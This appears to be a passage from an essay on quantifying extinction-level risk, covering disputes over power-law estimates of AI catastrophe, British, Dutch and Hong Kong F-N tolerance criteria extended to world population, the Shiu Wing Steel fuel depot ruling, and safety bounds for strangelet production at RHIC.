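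Steinhardt relied on judgement to estimate the risk from AI. His base rate gives a 5% chance over 25 years of a disaster that kills 10% of humanity, and he expected AI to add another 10 percentage points. He thought AI could copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate in large groups, features it shared with past causes of catastrophe.

### The dispute over power laws for AI deaths

On 20 November 2024, Grilo and Michael Dickens argued over whether deaths from AI would follow a power law, in the EA Forum comments on Dickens's *Where I Am Donating in 2024*. Grilo asked how likely human extinction was within ten years. Dickens gave off-the-cuff figures of a 20% chance of superintelligent AI in that time and a 30% chance overall that AI causes extinction. Grilo multiplied them to get 6%. His own estimate was below one in a million.

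Grilo then tested the 6% against a power law. He used a tail index of 1.60, the average of several fits to battle deaths, which he took to mean that a toll ten times as large is about 40 (10^1.6) times as rare. A 6% chance of losing everyone would then imply a 239% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity, which is impossible.

This contradiction probably comes from confusing two exponents. If F(N) falls as 1/N^α, the frequency of events close to N falls as 1/N^(1+α), and either α or 1 + α may be quoted as the power law's exponent. A slope of −1.6 for F(N) is much steeper than the −0.5 implied by Braumoeller's figures and the −0.63 that Cirillo and Taleb estimated. If 1.60 is 1 + α, the slope is −0.6 and a tenfold larger toll is about a quarter as likely. A 6% chance of losing everyone then implies a 24% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity, which is high but possible.

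Dickens accepted the arithmetic but rejected the power-law curve, because in the model he found most plausible, superintelligent AI kills either everyone or nobody. He thought power laws often suited mixtures of different kinds of events, such as mass deaths from all causes combined, but might not suit AI catastrophes. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity at about one in 1,000. His example was a country that hands its nuclear arsenal to an AI, which then attacks cities.

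Grilo replied that he had asked about losing *at least* 10% of the population, which can't be less likely than losing everyone. Dickens's answers therefore imply a chance of about 6.1% at 800 million deaths and 6% at 8 billion, a plateau with a point mass at the end. The corrected power law falls from 24% to 6% over the same range. The disagreement is about events between those sizes, which have an 18% chance under the power law and about 0.1% under Dickens's answers.

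Grilo also argued that a power law overestimates extinction because real tails fall faster as they approach 100%. Under a power law, deaths are as likely to go from 8 billion to 16 billion as from 4 billion to 8 billion, and he reasoned that the true curve must reach zero at a 100% loss. But F(N) has to be zero only *above* W, as the asteroid curve showed.

Grilo's better evidence comes from data on yearly conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000, which he examined in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024). He found that the curve steepens sharply once a year's deaths exceed about 0.1% of humanity. A power law fitted to the 32 worst years gives a yearly chance of extinction of about 9 in a trillion. But conflict killed just under 1% of humanity in the worst of those years, so the estimate extends the curve a hundredfold beyond the data. Grilo acknowledged that the unobserved part might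 contain flatter stretches, which he called "dragon kings", but thought steeper ones could not be ruled out either.

Some tails thin for physical reasons. As Steinhardt explains, a pathogen that kills too many of its hosts can no longer spread, and a predator usually starves before it eats its last prey. The exceptions are pathogens that can live in another species and predators with a varied diet. Whether a hostile AI would face a similar limit depends on what it needs from people, and death tolls from past wars can't settle that question.

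Grilo had also fitted a power law to forecasts of small AI catastrophes, which gave a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction causes extinction before 2100. Dickens answered that even someone 99% confident in this model should get most of their extinction probability from the alternatives. If the remaining 1% is assigned to a model with a 10% chance of extinction, it contributes 0.1%, 25 times as much as the power law. This answer is sound, but Grilo and Dickens could still disagree about how much weight the alternative deserves.

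### What history can say about a process with no past cases

ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would take events that have been very rare or have never happened, so any estimate of its probability is deeply uncertain. Humanity's survival so far only loosely limits that probability. If the chance of extinction had been a constant 0.15% per year, humanity would still have had a 5% chance of lasting 2,000 years. We have no years of experience with an AI able to take control from humans, so the record sets no limit on the risk from one.

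Some analysts use the record of another hazard to estimate the risk from AI. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) lists several classes of events that might inform estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. One class includes a power law for deaths from bioterrorism and biological warfare, extended to 8 billion deaths. Applying this curve to AI assumes that bioterrorism resembles AI and that the curve keeps its shape far beyond any known attack.

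Even for war, the process that produced past deaths may differ from the one that will produce future deaths. In the comments on *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Stephen Clare argued that globalisation and new weapons had shifted the range of possible wars by the time of the Second World War, and that it has probably shifted again since. He conceded that his earlier power-law estimate of 0.0124% a year was too high. But he distrusted Grilo's preferred figure, equivalent to one extinction in more than 15 trillion years, given that nuclear-armed states are in open conflict. Grilo answered that the figure was a starting point drawn from history rather than his final estimate, and agreed that a number that small would make no sense for AI. *How bad could a war get?*, which Clare co-wrote, leaves open the shape of the curve for wars larger than any fought so far.

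*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". A basic insurance model requires estimates of how often events happen and how large the losses are. The paper argues that for advanced AI, analysts can't yet list the events, let alone give them probabilities. It proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

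A curve built from scenarios can have a point mass at world population, because the scenarios may include one in which everyone dies. It can also have a false plateau, because if nobody writes a scenario that kills around 3 billion people, the curve will be flat there whether or not such an event is possible.

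## British and Dutch tolerance lines extended to world population

Britain and the Netherlands both set limits on how often an industrial accident may kill many people at once. Their criterion lines can be extended to human extinction because the formulas give a tolerable frequency for any death toll. But officials drew the lines with chemical plants in mind, and some of their choices have a very large effect at 8 billion deaths despite having little effect at 100.

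### What the lines were made for

The British line began as a single point. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposed that a risk of killing 50 or more people in one accident is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, where people live close to several industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to them, and ministers decided that the danger, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE applied the limit to one industrial activity at a time, such as all the chemical units a company runs on one site, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. It called its criteria guidelines and warned that the limit might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

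A single point sets no limit for 10 deaths or for 500. In its later guidance to inspectors, HSE assumed that the point lies on a line with slope −1. Since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, the line is C(N) = 0.01/N. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) draws it from 1 death to 1,000. In the guidance, HSE also converts the line into an expected toll of 75,000, evidently in deaths per million years. That figure is consistent with the same range, because 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000) is about 0.075 deaths a year.

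The line isn't law, although Stanley and colleagues note that industry has accepted it for years. HSE relabelled the region above it from "intolerable" to "uncomfortably high", and had a policy of not enforcing risk reductions where the only concern was the number of people who might die together. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use*, reports HSE's estimate that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded the original point.

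The Dutch line comes from Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), a decree on the danger that hazardous sites pose to people outside them. Its reference frequencies are 1 in 100,000 per year for a death toll of 10, 1 in 10 million for 100 and 1 in a billion for 1,000. These points lie on C(N) = 0.001/N². The decree covers major chemical sites, certain railway yards, filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas, warehouses with more than ten tonnes of packaged dangerous goods, and refrigeration plants with more than 400 kg of ammonia. This line wasn't a hard limit either. An authority granting a permit had to compare the site's risk with the reference values and justify its decision. The Dutch have since changed to an approach based on "attention areas" around hazardous sites, described in Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid*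 (2020).

Lewis (2007), in *Risk Criteria*, found that the upper limits regulators used differed by a factor of more than 100. He thought the Dutch limit so restrictive that he questioned its merits. His plots end at 10,000 deaths.

### Slope as a measure of risk aversion

The slope of a line expresses the risk aversion of the people who set it. At slope −2, an accident that kills 100 people counts the same as 10,000 accidents that kill one person each, whereas at slope −1 it counts the same as 100 of them. Høj shows that a slope of −a is equivalent to making the disutility of an accident, a measure of how bad it is, proportional to n^a, where n is the number of deaths.

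Høj then values a single death at 7 million Swiss francs. An accident with 1,000 deaths costs 7 billion francs at a slope of −1 and 7 trillion at a slope of −2. The extra 6,993 billion would have to represent indirect consequences, and Høj recommends estimating those directly instead of leaving them implicit in the slope. At 8 billion deaths, a slope of −2 gives about 450 trillion trillion francs, or more than four trillion years of the world's economic output.

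The evidence that people have this aversion is weak. O'Donnell cites a literature review that found little sign that society objects to multiple deaths as such. People did react to dread, to the possibility that a government or company was to blame, and to what an accident revealed about future dangers. Lewis has a more practical reason for a steep slope, which is that a large accident can destroy the company responsible. In his example, a company thinks it could survive an accident that kills 10 people every 10 years, or one that kills 100 every 300 years, and the line through those two points has a slope of about −1.5. This is a sensible way for a company to plan, but it doesn't help in weighing human extinction, which no company would survive.

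### The limits at 8 billion deaths

| Deaths, N | British limit per year, 0.01/N | Dutch limit per year, 0.001/N² | British limit ÷ Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 10 million |
| 8 billion (W) | 1.25 × 10^(−12) | 1.6 × 10^(−23) | 80 billion |

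Extended to the world population, W, the British line allows one extinction every 800 billion years, about 57 times the age of the universe (about 14 billion years). The Dutch line allows one every 64 billion trillion years.

The two limits at W differ by eleven orders of magnitude. They already differ by three at 100 deaths, and the difference in slope adds the other eight. If both lines instead passed through HSE's point at 50 deaths, only their slopes would differ. At 100 deaths, a slope of −1 would then give a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a slope of −2 would give 1 in 20,000, so the choice of slope would matter little. At W, the two limits would differ by a factor of 160 million.

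The height of the line causes a similar problem, because L = 0.01 is an allowance for one site. Britain has about 1,400 such sites, so a single line for all of them together would have L = 14. Multiplying by another 120, to cover the world's population at the same rate, raises the limit at W to about 1 in 5 million per year. So even with the slope fixed at −1, one could defend any limit from 1 in 800 billion to 1 in 5 million per year, depending on what counts as one activity. The same scaling would leave the Dutch limit below 3 in a billion billion.

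No safety record could show that a technology meets the unscaled limits. A record of T years without an event rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/T per year. Showing that a technology meets the British limit this way would take 2.4 trillion years without an event.

Calculating a probability this small does not make it credible. If a dangerous situation arises once a year and four independent safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, all four fail together once in a trillion years, which just meets the British limit. Meeting the Dutch limit would take eight such safeguards. But the safeguards may share a weakness, and a one in a million chance per year that something defeats them all is 800,000 times the British limit. In the old dispute over reactors that fail to shut down, General Electric's figure would meet the British limit at W, while the rival figure of one in 1,000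 is 800 million times that limit.

Natural risk is also above the line. In the simplified asteroid example, impacts that would kill everyone occur at a rate of 10 per billion years, which is 8,000 times the British limit. A technology that added only a thousandth of that risk would still exceed the limit. HSE valued F-N curves partly because they allow comparison with the natural disasters that society has to live with. At W, this comparison makes the line look arbitrary, since meeting it would barely change humanity's total risk of extinction.

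### What a point mass does to the test

Suppose a technology can cause only one kind of accident, extinction, with probability p per year. F(N) equals p at every N up to W, while the criterion line keeps falling. The ratio of curve to line is

F(N) / C(N) = pN^a / L

which grows with N and is largest at W. The technology therefore passes if, and only if, p ≤ C(W) = L/W^a.

Adding limited-harm events barely changes this. If p is no higher than C(W), it takes up at most a share (N/W)^a of the limit at smaller N. On the British line, that share is one part in 80,000 at 100,000 deaths. The test then reduces to checking separately whether the limited-harm events stay below the line and whether p is below C(W).

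If a curve falls less steeply than the tolerance line, its ratio to the line is highest at the right-hand end, so that end determines the result even without a plateau. The asteroid example has a slope of about −0.8, and the power laws fitted to wars and epidemics have slopes of about −0.6, so their largest events matter most against a line with slope −1.

With p = 0.00001, the technology exceeds the British limit at W by a factor of 8 million and the Dutch limit by a factor of 640 million billion. On the plot, its plateau crosses the British line at 1,000 deaths, because 0.01/1,000 = 0.00001, and the Dutch line at 10 deaths, because 0.001/10² = 0.00001. The technology has no accidents of either size despite these crossings, and the only way to meet the limits is to lower p.

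Stanley and colleagues end the line at 1,000 deaths, where the British limit is exactly 0.00001 per year. A technology with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing everyone would then pass as just tolerable, because its plateau meets the line at the edge of the graph and never rises above it. Declining to extrapolate is therefore unsafe, since it gives every larger accident the same limit as one with 1,000 deaths.

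Both countries also limit the risk to any one person. If the technology kills everyone or no one, each person's yearly risk of dying from it is p. HSE put the limit for members of the public at 1 in 10,000 per year, while the limit in Staatsblad is 1 in a million for places such as homes, schools and hospitals. At p = 0.00001, the technology would be within the British individual limit but ten times over the Dutch one. The British individual limit is 80 million times more lenient than the British line at W, and would permit roughly a 1% chance of extinction per century. HSE remarked that its individual limits "rarely bite", because hazards that dangerous usually cause wider public concern first.

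### Evans and Verlander's inconsistency proof

The objections so far concern where to put the line, but Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected to using a line at all, because it can lead to unreasonable or inconsistent conclusions. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, set out the argument step by step. They score each system by v, the largest value of F(n)/C(n) at any n. A system with v = 1 is just tolerable, and in a choice between systems the one with the lowest v is preferred. This is a minimax rule, which minimises a maximum, so it depends only on the worst point of the curve.

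A point mass illustrates the first objection. Suppose a second technology has the same p = 0.00001 and also causes one accident a year that kills 1,000 people. The accident's ratio to the British line is about 100,000, but the ratio at W is 8 million, so both technologies have v = 8 million and the rule ranks them as equally bad. Preventing the yearly accident would save 1,000 lives a year without changing v.

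The inconsistency appears when two systems are combined. Evans and Høj use the line C(n) = 1/n. System 1 has 0.1 accidents a year, each with 10 deaths, and system 2 has 0.01 a year, each with 100 deaths. Both are just tolerable, because 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.01 × 100 = 1. Together they should be just tolerable as well, against a combined limit of 1/n + 1/n = 2/n. The combined curve has a height of 0.11 at 10 deaths and 0.01 at 100, so the ratios are

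- at 10 deaths, 0.11 × 10 / 2 = 0.55
- at 100 deaths, 0.01 × 100 / 2 = 0.5

The larger of these is v = 0.55, but consistency requires v = 1. The accidents are the same as before, but the pair now appears well within the limit.

An operator could exploit this. If both frequencies rise by 80%, each system alone has v = 1.8 and fails, but the combined pair has v = 0.99 and passes.

The problem arises only when the accidents differ in size. Two technologies that each have an extinction probability of exactly C(W), and no other accidents, still have v = 1 when combined. But a technology with both small accidents and an extinction risk can use the full allowance at each end of the line. On the British line, one accident in 100 years that kills one person uses the whole allowance at N = 1 and contributes 0.01 expected deaths a year. An extinction probability of 1.25 × 10^(−12) contributes another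 0.01. This doubles the technology's expected deaths, but its score is still 1 to nine decimal places.

Evans and Verlander's alternative is to minimise expected disutility, or average harm. An analyst assigns an accident with n deaths a disutility u(n), multiplies it by the accident's frequency, and adds up the results for all accidents. This is always consistent, because the total for a combined system is the sum of the totals for its parts. With u(n) = n, each of the two systems above has one expected death a year, and the pair has two, which equals the combined limit.

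Using expected disutility instead changes little for a pure point mass. If u(n) = n^a, the expected disutility is pW^a, and keeping it at or below L is the same test as p ≤ C(W). HSE moved in this direction in its guidance to inspectors, preferring expected deaths after research had questioned explicit aversion to large accidents. Its boundary of 0.075 deaths a year would allow an extinction probability of about 9 × 10^(−12), which is 7.5 times the limit from its line and equally impossible to verify.

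An analyst using expected disutility can treat extinction as a special case. A straight criterion line treats the death of 99% of humanity as only 1% or 2% less bad than the death of everyone. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse, because it also prevents all future generations, can give u(W) a much higher value. That value would have to come from ethics, since it can't be derived from records of industrial accidents. HSE listed the fear of irreversible harm to future generations among the concerns that have no generally agreed weighting.

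### Replies from defenders of the lines

Defenders of F-N curves argue mainly from practice. O'Donnell describes the curves as the generally accepted way to present societal risk. He acknowledges the complaint that they are not a disutility function and cites a 1998 reply by Hirst. He considers a single figure for expected deaths less informative than a curve. Lewis adds that such a figure does not show whether people would die one at a time or all at once, and that it often favours the design that needs the fewest workers on site. He knew of no organisation that sets a limit on expected deaths. These objections to a single figure are reasons to look at the curve, but Evans and Verlander could accept them without agreeing that a tolerance line should decide the result.

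Lewis also suggests that the line may serve only as a trigger, so that a project above it goes to senior managers for closer examination. An inconsistent score does less harm if nobody decides on the score alone. This is a good answer for a chemical plant, where a modest redesign may bring the curve back below the line. For the technology with p = 0.00001, making extinction a million times less likely would still leave the risk at eight times the British limit, so the technology would fail a pass-or-fail test both before and after the improvement.

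What counts as one system is unsettled even in ordinary use. O'Donnell warns that a measure with built-in aversion to large accidents could encourage "salami slicing", in which a developer divides a project into parts that look acceptable separately. The Federal Railroad Administration report recommends judging a whole rail route instead of each mile, because under a per-mile limit a long route could pass while a short one with the same expected deaths failed. *Cover Note Amendments to Guidance on TLUP* (2026), from Ireland's safety regulator, the HSA, warns that adjacent developments near hazardous sites may together make the risk unacceptable. If many companies build a technology that could cause extinction, a separate limit for each would let the total risk grow with the number of companies.

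A falling line also permits accidents of every size at some frequency, because C(N) is above zero at every N. It therefore can't represent the view, which HSE recorded in 2001, that society finds some consequences "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Ruling out a size requires a vertical line, such as the one Hong Kong uses at 1,000 deaths.

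## Hong Kong's 1,000-death limit and the fuel tank case

In Hong Kong, the criterion line for hazardous sites slopes down in the usual way until it reaches 1,000 deaths, then drops vertically from 1 in a million per year to 1 in a billion. An accident that kills 900 people is tolerable at a frequency of about 1 in 900,000 per year, while one that kills 1,000 must be more than a thousand times rarer. The Hong Kong Planning Department says the vertical line is meant to avoid major disasters with more than 1,000 deaths.

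### Why a crowded city drew a vertical line

*A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* (Hung and Lee, 2020), written by two officials of the Environmental Protection Department, describes how the guideline developed. The government published an interim version early in 1990, although another official text, *The Environment*, says it had been using interim guidelines since 1988. The interim version divided the plot into acceptable and unacceptable regions, and applied only to new or expanded installations and to new development near existing ones. The current version, from 1993, also covers existing installations and adds an ALARP region. Both versions have the vertical line, and both count only deaths outside the site.

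The main reason for the vertical line is Hong Kong's population density. The city has almost 6,900 people per square kilometre of land, and only about a quarter of the land is built up, so a store of chlorine or liquefied gas can easily end up beside several thousand people. A sloping line would allow this if a deadly accident were infrequent enough. The vertical line is meant to keep hazardous plants out of crowded areas and to prevent new housing from being built near existing plants.

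The 1,000-death limit applies only down to a frequency of 1 in a billion per year, so it isn't a complete ban. Hung and Lee describe anything rarer as "effectively non-credible", and assessors may leave it out.

The Director of Environmental Protection, who approves assessments of large projects, has called the 1,000-death limit the most stringent risk guideline in the world. At 1,000 deaths it is 10,000 times stricter than the British line, but the claim is debatable. The Dutch line passes through the same point and is a hundred times stricter than Hong Kong's at 100 deaths, though the Dutch values are not a hard limit.

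The guideline has had practical effects. The government moved an explosives depot from near the urban area to caverns in a bay with no access by land, and relocated oil terminals. Under the planning rules, officials normally refuse sizeable developments close to a hazardous installation. In 1987, these installations exposed about 83,000 people to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 100,000, Hong Kong's limit for individuals. By 2000 the number was zero, and Hung and Lee report that every installation now complies with the guidelines.

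### The tank failure that nobody quantified

The guideline's hardest test was an aviation fuel depot that the Hong Kong Airport Authority wanted to build next to a steel mill. Officials did not class the depot as one of these installations, but the rules on environmental permits applied the same guideline to it. The plans allowed for up to 12 tanks, each holding 35,000 cubic metres. A wall 4.6 metres high would contain leaks, but if a full tank burst all at once, fuel could surge over the wall and into a mill full of hot steel. The mill ran day and night and employed about 300 people.

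The depot needed an environmental permit, and under the instructions for its risk assessment, the assessment had to cover all hazardous scenarios that might cause deaths. The Authority's report listed the sudden loss of a tank's entire contents as one of them, then dismissed the known causes. Builders would check the steel and welds, so the report treated defects as unlikely, and staff would monitor corrosion and settlement. Lightning might tear off a tank's roof and the top row of plates. Those plates made up about a tenth of the tank's height, so the report assumed that a "catastrophic failure" would release 10% of the fuel. Only an aircraft crash could release more, and the site was not near the flight path.

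In April 2002, the Director's staff agreed with the Authority that a 100% loss was not credible and did not need to be quantified. The report therefore included a calculation only for the 10% loss. The Director approved it and issued the permit that August, and the mill's owner, Shiu Wing Steel, went to court.

The first judge held that the report had to quantify only the scenarios that the Director judged to need it. In *Shiu Wing Steel Limited v Director of Environmental Protection* (2005), the Hong Kong Court of Appeal agreed by two judges to one. The majority thought the duty covered only events that experts predicted or expected at this depot. One of them mentioned a Martian attack, and everyone agreed that an assessment could ignore fanciful scenarios. The dissenting judge replied that a 100% loss was nothing like a Martian attack, because it had happened at other depots.

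### Why the final court disagreed

In the third ruling, *Shiu Wing Steel Limited v Director of Environmental Protection* (2006), the Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal reversed the other two and quashed both the approval and the permit. The judges found that nobody could know whether the depot met the guideline, but they did not find that it was dangerous.

Their main argument is based on the plot, whose vertical axis runs down to 1 in a billion per year. At 1,000 deaths, even that frequency is unacceptable. Nobody "expects" or "predicts" an event so rare, so assessors who included only the events they expected would never produce the frequencies that the lower part of the plot is used to judge.

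The judges also distinguished between ruling out a scenario and ruling out its known causes. The Authority had ruled out a 100% loss by ruling out each known way it could happen, but tanks have failed for reasons that nobody foresaw when they were built. An assessor should therefore start with the rate at which similar tanks have failed, whatever the cause, and adjust it for the design of this depot. The assessor can use expert judgement to make that adjustment, but not to decide that no figure is needed.

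A department official had testified that assessors in Hong Kong usually did not quantify risks that good engineering had made insignificant, and that very low risks were in the acceptable region anyway. The judges called this "clearly mistaken", since nobody can tell which region a risk is in before calculating it. They also pointed out that omitting the number had kept it from the public, who had a right to comment on the report.

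The figures in the case support them. The Authority's own report had listed published estimates of the chance that a tank would suddenly fail, from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 100,000 per year. Even the lowest estimate is 200 times the 1-in-a-billion floor. For 12 tanks together, the range is about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 8,000 per year.

If the worst outcome was the death of all 300 mill workers, the sloping part of the line applies, because 300 is below 1,000. The limit is then 0.001/300, or about 1 in 300,000 per year. At the low end of the range of burst frequencies, the depot would pass even if every burst tank killed everyone at the mill. At the high end, it would pass only if fewer than about 1 burst in 36 did. Whether the depot passed therefore depended on how often the fuel would clear the wall, catch fire and trap people, and the report had not worked out any of this for a 100% loss.

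### Quantifying first and discarding later

Since the judgment, according to Hung and Lee, assessors can no longer drop an accident just because they think it unlikely. They must assess every event with a frequency above 1 in a billion per year. They may drop rarer events, but if there are several, they must first add up their frequencies and consider the total.

The Authority commissioned a new assessment of the depot. ESR Technology's *Hazard To Life Assessment* divides the sudden loss of a tank into 12 scenarios, which combine three causes (a failed bottom seam, a wall that splits open from top to bottom, and an aircraft impact) with four fuel levels. It also gives numbers for events that it describes as possibly inapplicable. One is an explosion of fuel vapour in the open air, which is hard to imagine in normal operation because this fuel gives off flammable vapour only above 38°C and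 Hong Kong's record temperature is 36.1°C.

The assessment's figures for tankers near the jetty show why the adding-up rule is needed. One outcome is that a tanker runs aground or collides, loses its whole cargo, and the fuel catches fire. For the largest tankers in the first phase running aground, the calculation is

0.0000688 groundings a year × 0.015 that fuel spills × 0.02 that the whole cargo is lost × 0.008 that it ignites = 1.65 × 10^(−10) per year

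This is well below the floor. But the table has six such rows, for two kinds of accident and three sizes of tanker, and five of them are below 1 in a billion. An assessor who judged each row separately would discard all five, although together they come to about 2.5 in a billion, which is above the floor. Any risk can be missed this way if the event is divided into enough variants and nobody adds them up.

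The judgment relied on the wording of the instructions for this depot, and officials can write different instructions. *First Phase Development of the New Territories North* (2024), an assessment for a new town, uses the same 1,000-death line, but its instructions were to identify hazardous scenarios and then "determine a set of relevant scenarios" to quantify. That wording could allow the kind of selection the Authority had made, although the judges' point that a risk's region is not known before the risk is calculated would still apply.

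### One limit for every toll above 1,000

The vertical line can be extended to world population by giving every toll of 1,000 or more the same limit.

| Deaths, N | British limit per year | Dutch limit per year | Hong Kong limit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 1 in 1 billion |
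| 8 billion (W) | 1.25 × 10^(−12) | 1.6 × 10^(−23) | 1 in 1 billion |

An F-N curve never rises, so if it is at or below 1 in a billion at 1,000 deaths, it stays at or below that level up to W. The part of the plot from 1,000 deaths to W therefore needs only one check, F(1,000) ≤ 10^(−9). For a technology whose only severe outcome is extinction, the check becomes p ≤ 10^(−9).

Hong Kong's rule suits a point mass well because the limit on extinction no longer depends on the slope of the line or on whether the event kills everyone or leaves a few million survivors. An analyst who is confident that an accident would kill more than 1,000 people, but can't say how many more, can still apply the test. The example technology, with p = 0.00001, fails it by a factor of 10,000.

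The drawback is that the test treats a factory explosion with 1,000 deaths and the end of humanity as equally bad. Hong Kong's limit is stricter than the British line below 10 million deaths and more lenient above that, by a factor of 800 at W. A measure that turned a likely extinction into a likely disaster with 1,000 deaths would not improve the test result. Anyone applying the idea to extinction would probably want a second vertical line further right, with a lower limit.

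The floor also has a different effect at W. Ignoring a 1-in-a-billion annual chance of 1,000 deaths leaves out a millionth of a death per year, a negligible amount for a chemical plant. Ignoring the same chance of extinction leaves out 8 deaths per year, about a hundred times the total that would be tolerable from a whole site under HSE's guidance. The adding-up rule matters more here too. An analyst might list 50 ways for a technology to kill everyone, each with a chance of 1 in 2 billion per year. All 50 have the same death toll, so they form a single point mass of 25 in a billion per year.

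Leaving the worst case off the plot would be a far larger error. Doing so for the fuel depot left out an accident that might have killed 300 people, and in the worked example it would leave out nearly all of the 80,000 expected deaths a year.

### How far the comparison with a fuel tank holds

The judges could insist on a number because there was data to estimate one. Thousands of similar tanks exist, a database records their accidents, and the published failure rates differ by a factor of 50. No record could directly confirm the tanker estimate of 1.65 × 10^(−10), but analysts calculated it by multiplying four factors based on shipping data and earlier studies. Extinction has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates. In their exchange about AI, Dickens's and Grilo's estimates of the chance of extinction within ten years differed by a factor of at least 60,000.

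The judgment does not clearly cover such a case. Its test for including a scenario was whether it had happened at similar projects, and no technology has ever caused human extinction. A developer could argue that extinction is fanciful, like the Martians. But calling an event fanciful is a claim about its probability, and under the Hong Kong guideline that probability would have to be less than 1 in a billion per year. That is a very strong claim to make without a calculation. Even Grilo's upper limit for extinction from AI, one in a million over ten years, is 1 in 10 million per year, a hundred times that threshold.

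A duty to quantify can also produce a bad number. An analyst with no data can write down 10^(−10) as easily as 10^(−3), and 10^(−10) would take extinction off the plot again. For an event with no historical record, the duty is useful because it makes the analyst publish the estimate and the reasons for it, so others can challenge them.

The 1 in a billion cut-off isn't a natural boundary between the possible and the impossible either. Hung and Lee note that the Netherlands uses the same cut-off, but this shows only that two governments found it convenient. In the simplified asteroid example, impacts that kill everyone happen ten times as often as that. The Hong Kong Civil Engineering and Development Department (2025) says that choosing criteria like its own for landslides involves social and political considerations as well as science. In the Geotechnical Engineering Office's *Landslides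 and Boulder Falls from Natural Terrain* (1998), consultants benchmarked the landslide criteria against the 1993 guideline. The department still describes them as interim 27 years later.

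## Particle colliders: judging a risk with no outcome between nothing and everyone

The fuel depot in Hong Kong might have killed anywhere from one mill worker to all 300, but in 1999 physicists had to judge a hazard that would kill either everyone or no one. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, was about to smash gold nuclei together at record energies, and some people feared that a collision might create a particle able to consume the Earth. The F-N curve for this hazard is a flat line from one death to the world population, at a height equal to the probability of the disaster, p.

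### The killer strangelet

Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains many strange quarks. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, described how a strangelet might destroy the Earth. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract a nucleus, which is positive, and absorb it. It could then become negative again by capturing electrons, and attract another nucleus. Once it reached about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would sink to the centre of the Earth. It might keep growing until it had turned the whole planet into a ball of strange matter about 100 metres in radius.

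Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review this scenario and two others, a black hole and a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the published version of their report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions for a dangerous strangelet. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough to do harm, a collision must be able to make such a lump, and the lump's stable form must have a negative charge. The physicists thought each condition unlikely. Strangelets are cold and dense, while the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.

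A positively charged strangelet would attract electrons and sit harmlessly in matter like an unusual atom. If a negatively charged one turned into a stable positive one early on, it would stop growing. So even a chain reaction that started and then failed would probably kill nobody, which is why the scenario has no outcome between killing nobody and killing everyone.

### What the Moon and the stars rule out

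Heavy nuclei in cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei have struck iron in its surface about 10^28 times at energies at least as high as those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. Most strangelets made this way would move so fast that they would break up before coming to rest. To allow for this, Jaffe and colleagues counted only one collision in a million, which leaves 10^22. They expected RHIC to produce 2 × 10^11 gold collisions in ten years. Since the Moon has survived 10^22 collisions, the chance that any of RHIC's collisions would be fatal should be below about 2 × 10^11 / 10^22, or 2 × 10^(−11).

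That bound assumes that iron nuclei make strangelets as readily as gold nuclei and that lower energies are enough. If only very heavy nuclei striking at RHIC's energies count, the Moon's number of effective trials falls to 2 × 10^11, no more than RHIC itself would carry out, so the Moon's survival sets no limit on the risk.

RHIC's head-on collisions might produce slow strangelets, so Dar and colleagues considered a closer natural comparison, the occasional head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. A slow strangelet from one of these would drift until a forming star swept it up, and would later destroy the star in a supernova-like explosion. A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and the physicists assumed that strangelets could cause up to half that number in addition. This put the probability of producing such a strangelet below 10^(−19) per collision,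 or 2 × 10^(−8) over RHIC's ten years.

| Evidence | Assumption | Bound on p over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron will do, at lower energies | 2 × 10^(−11) | 0.12 |
| Moon | Only very heavy nuclei hitting iron, at lower energies | 2 × 10^(−6) | 12,000 |
| Moon | Iron will do, only at RHIC's energies | 10^(−5) | 60,000 |
| Moon | Only very heavy nuclei hitting iron, at RHIC's energies | none | 6 billion |
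| Supernovae | Strangelets destroy stars and planets fast | 2 × 10^(−8) | 120 |
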